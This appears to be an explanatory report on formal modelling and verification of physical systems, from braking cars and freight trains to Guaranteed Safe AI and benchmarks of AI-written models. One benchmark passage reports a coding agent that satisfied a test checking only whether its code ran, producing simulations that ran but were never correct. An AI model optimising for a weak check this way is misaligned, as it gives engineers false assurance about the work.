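# Building and validating formal models of physical and cyber-physical systems with AI

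## Formal models of physical systems and what makes them trustworthy

A formal model of a physical system is a mathematical description precise enough for a computer to check proofs about it. Engineers build such models of systems whose failures can kill people, including ground robots, railway control systems and ACAS X, a new generation of equipment for preventing mid-air collisions between aircraft. A test flight covers only one flight, while a proof can cover every flight the model allows, usually infinitely many. But the proof is about the model, so it applies to the real aircraft only if the model describes the aircraft accurately enough.

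An insulin pump and a train with automatic brakes are both cyber-physical systems, in which software controls or responds to a physical process. A model of such a system has to combine smooth and instantaneous change. Differential equations (equations for rates of change) describe how the train's speed rises and falls smoothly, while the software's commands switch from one instant to the next. A model that contains both kinds of change is called a hybrid system. Platzer's simplest example in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) is a bouncing ball. The ball moves smoothly under gravity, and its velocity flips from downward to upward when it touches the ground. A real ball takes a short time to squash and spring back, but the model leaves this out because an instantaneous flip is much easier to reason about.

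A formal world model is a mathematical description of how both a system and its surroundings behave, precise enough for machine-checked reasoning. For a train, the surroundings could include the track, the gradient, the weather and the train in front.

### A correct proof and a crash

A car travels at speed v towards a stationary obstacle and brakes with a constant deceleration b. After t seconds of braking, its speed is v − bt, which reaches zero at t = v/b. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v/2 × v/b = v²/(2b) metres before it stops. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with b = 5 m/s², the stopping distance is 400/10 = 40 metres.

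Suppose the obstacle is 42 metres away. A computer can check a proof that the car stops in time, with two metres to spare. Now suppose the road is wet, or the brake pads are worn, and the true b is 4. The car then needs 400/8 = 50 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 8 m/s, or about 29 km/h.

The proof is still correct, because a car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s does stop in 40 metres. But the proof doesn't apply to the car on the wet road, which can't brake that hard.

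### The form of a safety theorem

Safety theorems about hybrid systems usually have this form:

A → [α\*]S

Here A stands for the assumptions about the starting situation, α for a model of one round of the system's operation, and S for the property that ought to hold. The star repeats α any number of times, including zero, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run of". The whole line means that if A is true at the start, S is true after every run of the modelled system, however often it repeats. The notation comes from differential dynamic logic (dL), which Platzer developed for stating and proving properties of hybrid systems. The proof program KeYmaera X implements dL.

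Requiring S to hold after every run also rules out a trip in which the car hits something on the way and is standing safely at the end. In dL a differential equation may run for any length of time, so every moment of the trip is the end of some run, and S has to hold at all of them.

For the braking car, write x for its position and m for the position of the obstacle. Then the parts are:

- A: v ≥ 0, b = 5, and x + v²/(2b) ≤ m
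- α: position changes at rate v and speed changes at rate −b, for as long as v ≥ 0
- S: x ≤ m

The proof takes a few lines, because x + v²/(2b) stays constant while the car brakes. The theorem is an implication with A on its left-hand side. On the wet road "b = 5" is false, so A is false and the theorem does not guarantee its conclusion.

Assumptions are easy to miss. Platzer starts from the seemingly obvious claim that a ball released at height H never rises above H. His first formula for this claim is false because it allows the ball to be thrown upwards. He makes the theorem provable by assuming that the ball starts at rest, that gravity pulls downwards, and that c = 1, where c is the fraction of its speed that the ball keeps at each bounce. Platzer points out that no real ball has c = 1; he chose the value because it shortens the algebra.

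Both models contain a false number, but the consequences differ. A real ball loses speed at each bounce, so it stays below H by a wider margin, whereas a real car with weak brakes travels further than the theorem allows. Every model is wrong somewhere, and a good part of the modeller's skill is making sure the errors are on the safe side. One way to do this is nondeterminism, which means leaving a choice open in the model so that the proof must hold for every possible outcome. If the modeller replaces "b = 5" with "b is between 4 and 6", the theorem also covers the wet road. However, the car must then start braking 50 metres from the obstacle, even on days when 40 would be enough.

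The property S can also be the wrong one. A car that never moves always satisfies x ≤ m, and so does a car that brakes so abruptly that the lorry behind hits it.

### Verification and validation

Engineers use "verification" to mean showing that a model or program satisfies a stated property, and "validation" to mean showing, with evidence from the world, that a model is accurate enough for its intended use. Platzer says that one must build the right model as well as build the model right. He imagines renaming the file that contains the bouncing-ball proof from "bouncing-ball" to "car" and running the proof again. The proof would still succeed, but it would not make any car safer.

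The phrase "for its intended use" matters because no model is accurate under all conditions. Five metres per second squared may be a good figure for a dry test track. A model's operating domain is the range of conditions in which the modeller claims it holds. The crash above occurs when the car leaves that domain and nobody notices.

Pure mathematics has a small-scale version of the same problem. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for whole numbers a, b and c, and n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed. But Lean counts zero as a whole number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A person has to read it to notice that it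 differs from what Fermat meant.

The physical case is worse because the error is harder to detect. The misstated theorem is false, so no one will ever complete a proof of it, and that failure may lead someone to the mistake. The theorem with "b = 5" is true and provable, so its proof gives no warning when a car has bad brakes.

A model can also be validated without being verified, as Yang–Mills theory was for a long time. Physicists use it to describe three of the four fundamental forces and trust it because its predictions match measurements extremely well, but mathematicians could not show that its equations were mathematically sound. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its AI models had proved this, and in November a committee of five outside physicists said it was satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the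 physicist Edward Witten calls the proof a very important milestone but doubts that it will change how physicists work. His doubt seems reasonable, since physicists already trusted the theory because of the measurements.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes holding advanced AI systems to the standard that formal modelling sets for trains and aircraft. Its framework has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification states formally which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. A certificate is a mathematical object, such as a proof, that may be very hard to find but can be checked by a machine. When a full proof is infeasible, the verifier may instead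 supply an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

These parts correspond closely to the theorem above. The specification is S, the world model supplies A and the physical part of α, and the AI system takes the place of the controller inside α. The framework needs a world model because without one we could prove things only about the AI system's outputs. For example, we might prove that a network sends the command "brake" for every camera image of a certain kind. But whether the car then stops depends on the brakes, so proving that it stops requires a model that includes them.

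A realistic world model for a self-driving car needs much more than one number for the brakes. Dalrymple and colleagues would include the car's other components, the weather, the road layout, and the possible behaviour of people nearby. They ask that the model cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and that it include too many possibilities rather than too few where it can. Nobody has an accurate equation for the driver in the next lane, so the model can treat that driver nondeterministically, as someone who might do anything within a specified set of behaviours. The proof must then hold for every behaviour in that set.

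This gives a guarantee relative to the world model, a limitation that Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge and illustrate with a calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each time step, and the specification covers n steps, then a system with a proof relative to the model satisfies the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose ε is one in a million and the controller takes ten steps a second. The bound is 99.9% after a thousand steps, which take less than two minutes, and 37% after a million steps, or about 28 hours. The actual probability can be higher, because a momentary error in the model doesn't always lead to a violation of the specification. The proof doesn't establish the value of ε, which has to come from evidence about the world.

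The world may be too complicated to model well enough for this approach to work. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world that might be false. A world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so a regulator can dispute them. The history of bridge building partly supports their case. By the figures they cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade. But their reply doesn't address one advantage of testing, which is that a test drive in the rain takes account of worn tyres even if nobody thought to include tyres in the model. This is a reason to use both models and testing, which Dalrymple and colleagues also favour.

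AI researchers also use "world model" to mean the internal representation that a neural network learns from data and uses to predict what will happen next. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains why good prediction is not enough for a safety argument. A learned model may pick up that crashes are more frequent in poor visibility, but a safety engineer needs to know what happens to a particular vehicle when visibility drops below the level its designers assumed. Learned models usually do not include such assumptions and limits. Here, "world model" means the formal kind, though a formal model may have learned parts.

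### The steps of a modelling project

To build a trustworthy model, and not only a correct proof, a project goes through roughly these steps, each illustrated with the braking car.

1. Scope. The team decides which machine, which danger and which operating domain the model is for: this car, stationary obstacles, wet and dry asphalt, speeds up to 20 m/s.
2. Equations. They write down how the car moves and the rule by which the software decides to brake.
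3. Parameters. They find the numbers, which here means braking the car many times, with different tyres and loads, to learn what range b really has.
4. Proof. They prove A → [α\*]S and have a machine check the proof.
5. Comparison with measurements. They drive the real car, in conditions they did not use to set the parameters, and see whether it stops where the model puts it.
6. Monitoring. Once the car is in use, a runtime monitor (a program that checks during operation whether the system still behaves as its model predicts) compares the actual deceleration with the assumed range.
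7. Review. People outside the team examine the assumptions, the evidence and the proof, and decide whether the car may go on the road.

In practice, teams don't always work through these steps in order. If the model predicts that a car will stop at 40 metres and it stops at 46, the team goes back to the parameters, or to the equations if no plausible value of b explains the difference. Reviewers who join only at the end tend to find issues that the team should have settled at the beginning.

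The steps also have to agree with one another. Zou observes that requirements, simulations, monitors and safety arguments often rest on different models, each with its own definition of uncertainty or acceptable risk. Suppose the proof for the car assumes that b is at least 4, but another group sets the monitor to raise an alarm when b falls below 3.5. If a car has b = 3.7, the proof doesn't cover it and the monitor doesn't raise an alarm.

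### AI skill in coding and mathematics, late 2026

By the end of November 2026, AI systems were extraordinarily good at mathematics and good, though unreliable, at programming. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven leading models on a hundred difficult programming tasks in large, unfamiliar code bases. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3%, and on 80 of the tasks no model earned full credit in all five attempts.

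Success also varies considerably with the type of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports internal estimates that the company's coding agents succeed unaided on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The estimated rate ranges from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models.

Mathematics probably went first because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. This is why mathematicians could accept Alpöge's proof within about a day, even though it runs to 17 million lines of Lean and no person will ever read it through. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how a small piece of Lean, the kernel, tests each step against basic logical axioms, and how programmers have written the kernel several times in different languages, so that a bug in one version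 is unlikely to recur in another. With such a checker, it hardly matters how the proof was found or how many attempts failed first. The checker also helps in training. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues described a loop in which a model attempts proofs, the checker rejects the bad ones, and the model learns from the rest, with no human marking.

KeYmaera X offers much the same arrangement for hybrid systems. Its proofs can be trusted if a core of under 2,000 lines of code is correct, although it also relies on outside programs for arithmetic. It can therefore check proofs that an AI system writes about cars or trains.

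A proof checker verifies the proof of a formal statement, but not whether the statement means what was intended. This was manageable for the Riemann Hypothesis because experts had already vetted a formal statement of it in Mathlib, the standard Lean library. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Xena counts around 290 results in OpenAI's mass release of October 2026 that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. The braking car poses a different problem because its statement contains the number 5, and no library holds the correct value, so someone has to measure it by braking the car on a wet road.

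## Writing a physical system down as equations and rules

Describing a car's brakes with a single number, b, is a simplification, because real brakes don't engage instantly and they weaken as they heat up. Someone has to decide that this description is good enough before anyone can measure b on a wet road. A model of a whole vehicle contains dozens of such decisions, and a proof checker tests none of them. *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model* (Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) presents a freight-train model built by hand and explains most of the modeling choices, which makes it a useful baseline for judging what AI systems can do.

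### The train model

A signalling system sets the point that each train must not pass, called the end of movement authority. Safety software must stop the train before that point because another train may be standing beyond it, but stopping half a kilometre early wastes track. The equations come from two reports for the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail safety regulator. The later one, by Brosseau, Moore Ede and colleagues (2013), is about software that predicts a freight train's stopping distance.

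The modeller first picks the state variables, the quantities that the model tracks over time. Here they are the train's position p, its speed v, the acceleration q contributed by the air brakes, and a clock t that measures the time since the controller's last decision. The position p is the distance along the track, so the model treats the train as a point moving along a line, and hills and bends enter only as functions of p. Because the model doesn't include the couplings between cars, no proof about it can rule out a coupling snapping.

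Next come the forces. The engine pulls the train forward. Brakes, uphill slopes, friction in curves and resistance hold it back. Resistance follows a formula with four experimentally determined constants:

resistance = A·w + B·n + C·w·v + D·v²

Here w is the train's weight and n is its number of axles. The air brakes need a separate formula because the change in air pressure takes time to travel down the train. Their force rises linearly from an initial value to its maximum.

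Dividing every force by the train's mass gives accelerations. In slightly simplified notation, with a prime for "rate of change of", the continuous part of the model is:

- p′ = v
- v′ = a + max(q, −Q) + slope(p) + curve(p) + drag(v)
- q′ = r
- t′ = 1

Here a is what the controller commands from the locomotive, and r is the rate at which the air brakes build up. Braking accelerations are negative, so the "max" caps the air brakes at their full strength Q. The equations apply only while v ≥ 0 and t ≤ T. Without v ≥ 0, a braking train would stop and then accelerate backwards. The condition t ≤ T returns control to the software after at most T seconds.

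At each decision, the controller compares the distance left with a calculated stopping distance. If there is enough room, it may choose any acceleration the locomotive can produce or brake fully. Otherwise, it must brake fully. The train then moves according to the equations, and the cycle repeats. Many vehicle models have this structure. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses the form (ctrl; plant)\* to model a road vehicle that follows waypoints, where "plant" is the engineering term for the physical part. In that model, the control signal stays constant while the vehicle moves.

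### What to leave out and what to leave open

Curve friction and air resistance only slow a train down, so a model can safely set them to zero because it will then overestimate the stopping distance. A downhill slope lengthens the stopping distance, so the model has to include it. Earlier verified models of European and Chinese train control left out slope, curvature, resistance and air brakes. Kabra and colleagues argue that a controller with a correct safety proof can still cause collisions if its model leaves out the slope or the time air brakes take to build up force.

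Their simplest controller assumes the worst slope everywhere. Let k be the engine's greatest acceleration, s the acceleration that the steepest permitted downhill adds, and b the braking deceleration. The calculated stopping distance is then:

vT + (k + s)T²/2 + (v + (k + s)T)² / (2(b − s))

The first two terms are the distance covered if the train accelerates as hard as it can until the next decision. The last term is the braking car's stopping distance, v²/(2b), with a higher speed and weaker brakes. Suppose a train is travelling at 20 m/s, with k = 0.1, b = 0.5 and ten seconds between decisions. A 1% downhill slope adds about 0.1 m/s², and the formula gives 200 + 10 + 605 = 815 metres. On a railway with no slopes it gives 646 metres, so allowing for a hill that may not be there adds 169 metres.

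To recover some of this, Kabra and colleagues use the controller's map of the track and the limits railways place on how abruptly a slope may change. These limits mean that the slope a few seconds ahead can't differ much from the current one. But how much it can differ depends on how far the train travels in that time, which depends on its speed, which in turn depends on the slope. They therefore compute a crude upper limit on speed from the steepest slope, then use it to get a better bound on the slope ahead. They could repeat the calculation, with a smaller gain each time.

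Some simplifications are made only for the sake of the proof. An exact formula for the train's speed contains tangents, and no algorithm can settle every statement about real numbers that involves such functions. Algorithms can settle statements that involve only polynomials, though slowly, so Kabra and colleagues replaced the exact solution with polynomial bounds. They also split the motion into three cases: the air brakes are at full strength, they will reach full strength before the train stops, or the train will stop first. The split makes the proof easier to write without changing which journeys the model allows.

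The model deliberately leaves other things unspecified. The controller may choose any acceleration when there is room, so the theorem covers a cautious human driver, a fuel-saving program and a neural network. *Designing a Verified Train Protection System* (2023), a post about the same project for readers outside formal methods, describes the result as an envelope within which any existing controller can run. The track map can also vary within limits on slope and curvature, and the physical constants are symbols, so a railway can insert its own numbers without a new proof.

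One of the theorem's assumptions, b > s, requires the locomotive's own brakes to hold the train on the steepest slope. Kabra and colleagues simulate an underpowered train at rest on a 3% downhill. It starts rolling and passes its stopping point before the air brakes build up enough force to hold it.

They also compared their controller with the older FRA algorithm. In one scenario, a loaded freight train of about 75 cars runs at 97 km/h into a shallow dip. The older algorithm adds a safety margin and stops the train 616 metres short of the limit, about twice the shortfall the FRA work aims for. Without the margin, the train overruns the limit by nearly 3 metres. The verified controller stops it 101 metres short. The simulation uses the same force equation as the proof, so the comparison can show that a controller stops trains too early, but it can't show that the equation is wrong.

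### Textbook motion problems as a test of AI modelling

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of an informal description into a formal model or statement. *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models do this for 20 hard undergraduate problems about moving objects. The models had to translate each problem into differential game logic (dGL), which extends dL with a second player. One player, Angel, tries to reach a stated goal, and the other, Demon, tries to prevent it. Demon can represent anything that might hinder Angel, such as wind or a slow controller.

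The language model receives the problem, some advice on common syntax mistakes and up to four solved examples. KeYmaera X checks whether the answer is well-formed dGL. If it isn't, the language model receives the error messages and has up to three attempts to fix it. A checker then tests the meaning by symbolic execution, which runs the formal model with letters in place of numbers, working backwards from the end, to find the exact conditions under which Angel can win. Those conditions should be equivalent to the known solution. The checker also requires a minimum number of variables to change, because otherwise a formal model in which nothing moves could pass if it used the textbook answer as Angel's goal.

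Each language model had five independent tries at every problem, and its best try counted. With solved examples in the prompt, OpenAI's o3 solved 14 of the 20 problems (70%), GPT-4.1 solved 9 (45%) and GPT-4o solved 4 (20%). Without examples, GPT-4o solved none. No model was credited with solving the remaining six problems, but the best attempt at each may well be correct. The checker could not determine whether it was, so o3's 70% partly reflects the checker's limits. One of the six concerns drones that chase each other around a shrinking triangle, and the usual equation for their motion contains a square root that the checker can't handle. Another asks for the launch angle that minimizes a boat's drift, which becomes a game between Angel and Demon with too many possible sequences of events for the checker.

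All three language models are now far behind the best available. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper from the same group, used GPT-5 to find proofs for five difficult systems, but the researchers supplied the formal models, so it doesn't give a newer figure to replace the 70%. A rerun with current language models would probably produce better translations but get stuck at much the same place in the checker.

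One of the benchmark's problems shows how a model can go wrong. A point covers half a distance at speed v₀. It covers the rest at speed v₁ for half of the remaining time and at v₂ for the other half. What is its average speed over the whole trip? If the distance is d, the first half takes d/(2v₀) and the second takes d/(v₁ + v₂), so the average is:

2v₀(v₁ + v₂) / (2v₀ + v₁ + v₂)

With speeds of 10, 20 and 40 km/h and a distance of 120 km, the trip takes 6 + 2 = 8 hours and the average speed is 15 km/h.

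In the dGL version, Angel decides how long each of the three phases lasts, and tests at the end check that the phases met the problem's conditions. A second, imaginary point travels for the same time at constant speed v_avg. Angel wins if both points end in the same place, so she should be able to win only when v_avg is the true average.

Kabra and colleagues present a first model that looks correct but contains an error. It defines half the distance as the point's position when the first phase ends, so Angel can run every phase for zero seconds. Both points are then still at the start, every test succeeds, and Angel wins with any v_avg, even 1,000 km/h. Changing one assignment into a test fixes the model, because half the distance is then a fixed number that the point must reach.

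The repaired model still didn't match the textbook solution, but this time the error was in the textbook. Its formula holds only if d isn't zero, v₀ is positive and v₁ + v₂ is positive. If v₁ is 5 and v₂ is −5, for example, the formula gives an average of zero, but the point moves forward and then back, so it never covers the second half. A student can ignore such cases, but a train controller has to handle them because trains are often stationary.

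The checker found both faults by comparing the model with an existing solution. A team modeling a new insulin pump has no such solution. Best-of-five scoring has the same weakness, because it requires knowing which of the five attempts is right. Without an answer key, the team can still try special cases it understands and look for ways to win by doing nothing. Kabra and colleagues point out that engineers can also compare a physical model's predictions with measurements from test runs, which is an advantage over pure mathematics.

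### Formal models in Lean and UPPAAL

The Lean library for physics is much younger than Mathlib. *Lean4Physics* (2025) introduced PhysLib, which supplies units, dimensions and a growing set of physical theorems, along with a benchmark of college-level problems. To turn a question into a theorem, the researchers list its conditions and the relevant laws, then state the result to prove, so someone must already know the answer. For example, "How far does the car travel?" becomes "if a car moving at speed v slows at a constant rate b, it travels v²/(2b) before stopping".

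AI systems have made this work cheap. For *FormalScience* (2026), one physics expert used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 to produce 200 physics statements with complete Lean proofs within a month, or roughly ten per working day. The computing cost about 50 US dollars, and the expert's salary must have cost far more. But the project started from written-out derivations, which is easier than starting from a machine. The proofs take the physical laws as assumptions, like "b = 5" for the braking car.

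Engineers can also get AI help inside tools they already use. UPPAAL is a program that checks models of systems with precise timing, such as network protocols and controllers. In *UPPAAi*, Dolog, Larsen and colleagues (2026) connected it to a language model that drafts and debugs models in conversation with the user, while UPPAAL verifies them. They found the language model extremely helpful in seven case studies, partly because it suggested features the user hadn't asked about. Seven case studies can't establish a success rate, though. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a review of similar tools, mentions researchers who corrected the generated models by hand before checking them.

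### Models that run and models that are right

Most engineering models are simulations, which compute what a system does from one starting situation at a time and come without a proof. Writing one still requires choosing equations, connecting components and getting the units right, and there is far more evidence about how well AI systems do this. Four benchmarks measure separately whether a simulation runs and whether it is correct.

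In *ModiGen*, Xiang, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked AI systems for 126 components in Modelica, a language in which engineers state physical equations directly. Each component had to load, contain a consistent set of equations, simulate, and reproduce the output of a reference component. In *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models*, Stürmer, Knack and colleagues (2026) had AI systems write code that converts descriptions of pumps, pipes and tanks into working simulations. They gave a coding agent a test that checked only whether the code ran, and told the agent to keep revising the code until it passed.

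*SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set 101 tasks in ten fields using Simulink, a program in which engineers build models as block diagrams. It tested each finished model in scenarios that the AI system hadn't seen, including faults and extreme conditions. *EasyFoam* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks in computational fluid dynamics (CFD), the simulation of flowing air and liquids. It accepted a result only if the simulation finished, was numerically sound and met the task's criteria for the physical quantities it was supposed to find.

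| Benchmark | AI system | Runs | Is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | GPT-4o, one attempt | 27% | 24% |
| Stürmer and colleagues, Modelica code | Kimi-K2.5 as a coding agent | 92% | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 86% | average score 43 out of 100 |
| Yin and colleagues | EasyFoam, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72% | 6% |

Each benchmark defines success differently, so the columns on the right aren't comparable with each other. The gap within each row is more informative. The Modelica components GPT-4o wrote were correct in about nine cases out of ten when they simulated, while the CFD simulations EasyFoam completed were correct in about one case out of twelve. A likely reason is that a single component leaves little room for error once its equations are consistent, whereas a flow simulation can run to the end with the wrong turbulence model.

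The 6% probably makes AI systems look worse than they are, because Yin and colleagues ran every system on the same fairly light language model and counted a criterion as unmet when evidence for it was missing. EasyFoam finished 98% of an older, easier set of tasks and got 41% accepted. The same pattern appeared earlier in *CFDLLMBench* (2025), where the best system scored 0.836 out of 1 for execution but succeeded on 34% of the basic cases.

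AI systems tend to fix the errors that are reported to them. *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026) found that agents handled missing files and bad syntax, which produce error messages, more easily than an obstacle missing from the simulation's grid, which produces none. The zero in the table fits this pattern, because the agent's only feedback was whether its code ran, and it produced code that met that test.

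An engineer cannot reliably judge a model by its resemblance to a familiar one. Zhang and colleagues had experts sort 95 of Claude's models by how closely they resembled the reference. Of the 39 close matches, seven scored zero, while half of the 24 best models differed noticeably from the reference. Across the six AI systems tested, scores were lowest for behaviour across the whole operating domain and for recovery from disturbances, which matter most in a safety case. Of the 31 best-scoring models from one run, eight had diagrams whose layout the experts called severely disordered, a problem for human reviewers.

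AI systems can write tests as well as models, and the tests themselves can be checked. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) does this for finite element analysis, which computes the stresses in a structure by dividing it into small pieces. An AI-written test is considered good only if it accepts a correct program and rejects programs with known errors. A team modelling a train could similarly flip the sign of the slope, or delete the delay in the air brakes, and check whether its tests detect the error.

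Like the kinematics benchmark, all of these benchmarks rely on reference solutions or criteria that experts prepared in advance. A team modeling a new machine has neither, but it can still ask for several drafts, since they now take little effort to produce. If one draft includes the delay in the air brakes and another doesn't, the team can compare their predicted stopping distances to see how much the delay matters. But drafts from the same language model may well have the same omissions, and if all of them leave out the delay, the team will discover this only by testing the brakes on a real train.

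## Estimating a model's equations and parameters from measurements

System identification means estimating a model's equations and parameters from measurements, such as the times, speeds and distances recorded when testing a real train's brakes. *Nonlinear System Identification* (Schoukens and Ljung, 2019) is a guide to it for practising engineers, and one of its examples is a pair of water tanks at Uppsala University.

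### Fitting a model to two water tanks

A pump lifts water into the upper tank. The water drains through a small hole into the lower tank, then through another hole back into the reservoir. The experimenters control the pump's voltage and measure the water level in the lower tank only.

They first choose a family of models, which means equations that still contain unknown numbers. Water leaves a hole at a rate proportional to the square root of the depth above it, so a natural choice is:

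- x₁′ = k₄u − k₁√x₁
- x₂′ = k₂√x₁ − k₃√x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the levels in the upper and lower tanks, u is the pump voltage, and k₁ to k₄ are unknown constants.

Next they excite the system, which means driving it in enough different ways to estimate the constants. Under a steady voltage both levels would settle, and a constant level gives no information about how quickly the tanks fill, so the experimenters varied the voltage as a mixture of slow and fast sine waves. They recorded the level every four seconds for 68 minutes, then made a second recording to test the finished model on fresh data.

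A computer then fits the constants. It simulates the tanks with trial values, adds up the squared differences between simulated and measured levels, and adjusts the values until it can't make the sum any smaller.

The differences that remain are the residuals. If the equations are right, the residuals are random measurement errors. If each residual resembles the one before it, or if the residuals rise and fall with the pump voltage, something is missing from the equations. For example, the two equations above don't account for the upper tank overflowing at high voltages, when some of the water misses the lower tank.

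A model can fit measurements better without describing the physics better. When researchers added two terms for energy lost in the flow, the fit improved far more than such losses could explain. The constants in those terms were compensating for other errors in the model, so their values did not measure the losses.

Schoukens and Ljung also warn against using a model beyond the data it was fitted to, unless physical knowledge supports doing so. They fitted a model to one type of recording from an oscillator that behaves like a weight on a spring whose stiffness changes as it stretches. The model made much larger errors on a second type of recording, although the driving force had almost the same maximum and the same mix of frequencies. The second driving force had pushed the oscillator into positions and speeds that it never reached under the first.

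### A lower bound for the brakes

The braking car has only one unknown constant, b. Suppose a team brakes it from 20 m/s six times on a dry test track and six times on a wet one. Since d = v²/(2b), each stopping distance d gives b = 200/d.

| Track | Stopping distances (m) | b (m/s²) | Mean b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 38, 39, 40, 40, 41, 42 | 5.26, 5.13, 5.00, 5.00, 4.88, 4.76 | 5.0 |
| Wet | 47, 48, 49, 50, 52, 55 | 4.26, 4.17, 4.08, 4.00, 3.85, 3.64 | 4.0 |

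The mean of all twelve values, 4.5, gives a predicted stopping distance of 44 metres, but every wet stop was longer. The wet mean of 4.0 gives 50 metres, and two of the six wet stops were still longer than that.

The usual 95% confidence interval for the wet mean runs from 3.76 to 4.24. It applies to the average stop, and two of the six measured values lie outside it. More tests would narrow it around the true average, but individual stops would vary as much as before.

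A safety proof needs a value of b that nearly every stop exceeds. The six wet values have a standard deviation of 0.23. If wet stops follow a bell curve, we can be 95% confident that at least 99% of them brake harder than the mean minus 5.06 standard deviations, a multiplier taken from standard tables. This gives b = 2.85 and a stopping distance of 70 metres. The subtraction is this large because there are only six stops. Thirty stops with the same mean and spread would reduce the distance to about 60 metres.

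In the theorem A → [α\*]S, the assumption "b = 5" then becomes "b ≥ 2.85". If the team had used the mean instead, the theorem would not apply to roughly half of all wet stops. The lower bound holds only for this car, with these tyres and this depth of water, and six stops are too few to confirm that the bell curve is right for the rare stops with very weak braking.

The European Train Control System (ETCS) has an on-board computer that brakes the train if the driver fails to. The computer multiplies the train's nominal deceleration by two correction factors, according to the European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020).

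One factor covers the variation between brake parts on dry rails. Engineers can calculate it by Monte Carlo simulation, which simulates many emergency stops with randomly varied components. The track manager chooses how cautious the factor should be. In the agency's high-speed example, the factor is about 0.8, and the chance that a stop on dry rails is weaker than assumed is one in a billion. That probability depends on the statistical model of the brake parts, because it is too small to measure with test stops.

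The other factor accounts for wet rails. The agency calls the physics of braking on them extremely difficult to model, so engineers take this factor from field tests. It is 0.893 in the same example. Together, the two factors reduce the deceleration to about 71% of its nominal value, which makes the braking distance about 40% longer.

These calculations need detailed data about the train, which a freight operator who couples different wagons together every day doesn't have. For such trains, the driver enters a single percentage for braking power, and a formula converts it into a deceleration. According to the European Railway Agency, the converted figures have no physical meaning. Engineers checked the formula against many measured stops, and it applies only up to 200 km/h and up to fixed train lengths. In the agency's example of a three-coach passenger train travelling at 160 km/h, ETCS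 signals the driver to start braking 2,107 metres before the stopping point if it uses the train's own data. If it uses the formula, the signal comes at 2,464 metres, which is 357 metres earlier.

### Different parameters, same measurements

All twelve of the car's stops began at 20 m/s, and this hides a problem. Suppose the brakes take τ seconds to engage, during which the car keeps its speed. The stopping distance is then vτ + v²/(2b). Compare two versions of the car on the wet track:

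- No delay and b = 4: from 20 m/s it stops in 50 metres.
- A delay of half a second and b = 5: from 20 m/s it stops in 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

Stops from 20 m/s, however many are measured, cannot distinguish the version with a delay from the version without one. From 10 m/s, the version without a delay predicts a stopping distance of 12.5 metres, and the version with a delay predicts 15. If the team wrongly assumes no delay and has the car brake 13 metres from an obstacle, the car hits it at about 16 km/h. From 30 m/s, the version without a delay predicts the longer distance, 112.5 metres against 105.

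The model is not identifiable in this experiment. *Think before you fit* (2025) defines a model as identifiable in a given experiment if different parameter values always lead to different probability distributions for the data. The team can easily fix the problem here by also braking from 10 m/s.

Sometimes collecting more data of the same kind can't determine a model's parameters. In the water-tank example, if neither tank overflows, the upper tank could be replaced by one with four times the floor area and a hole twice as large without changing the flow into the lower tank. The same volume of water would be a quarter as deep, so it would flow through each unit of the hole's area half as fast, and the larger hole would make up the difference. An experimenter who measures only the lower tank therefore can't distinguish the two upper tanks, even with perfect instruments and unlimited time.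 But because their water levels differ by a factor of four, the two upper tanks will usually overflow at different pump settings.

Engineers call this structural non-identifiability. *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) lists the remedies: measuring something else, taking one of the constants from another source, or combining several constants into one that the data determine. For the tanks, measuring the level in the upper tank with a ruler would be enough.

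These problems are hard to find by inspection when a model has many constants. Simpson and Baker (2024), in *Parameter identifiability, parameter estimation and model prediction for differential equation models*, use a general check called the profile likelihood. They hold one constant at a series of trial values, refit all the others each time, and record how well the best result matches the data. If the match gets clearly worse on both sides of the best value, the data determine the constant, and the values with an acceptable match form its confidence interval. If the match stays equally good, the data don't determine the constant.

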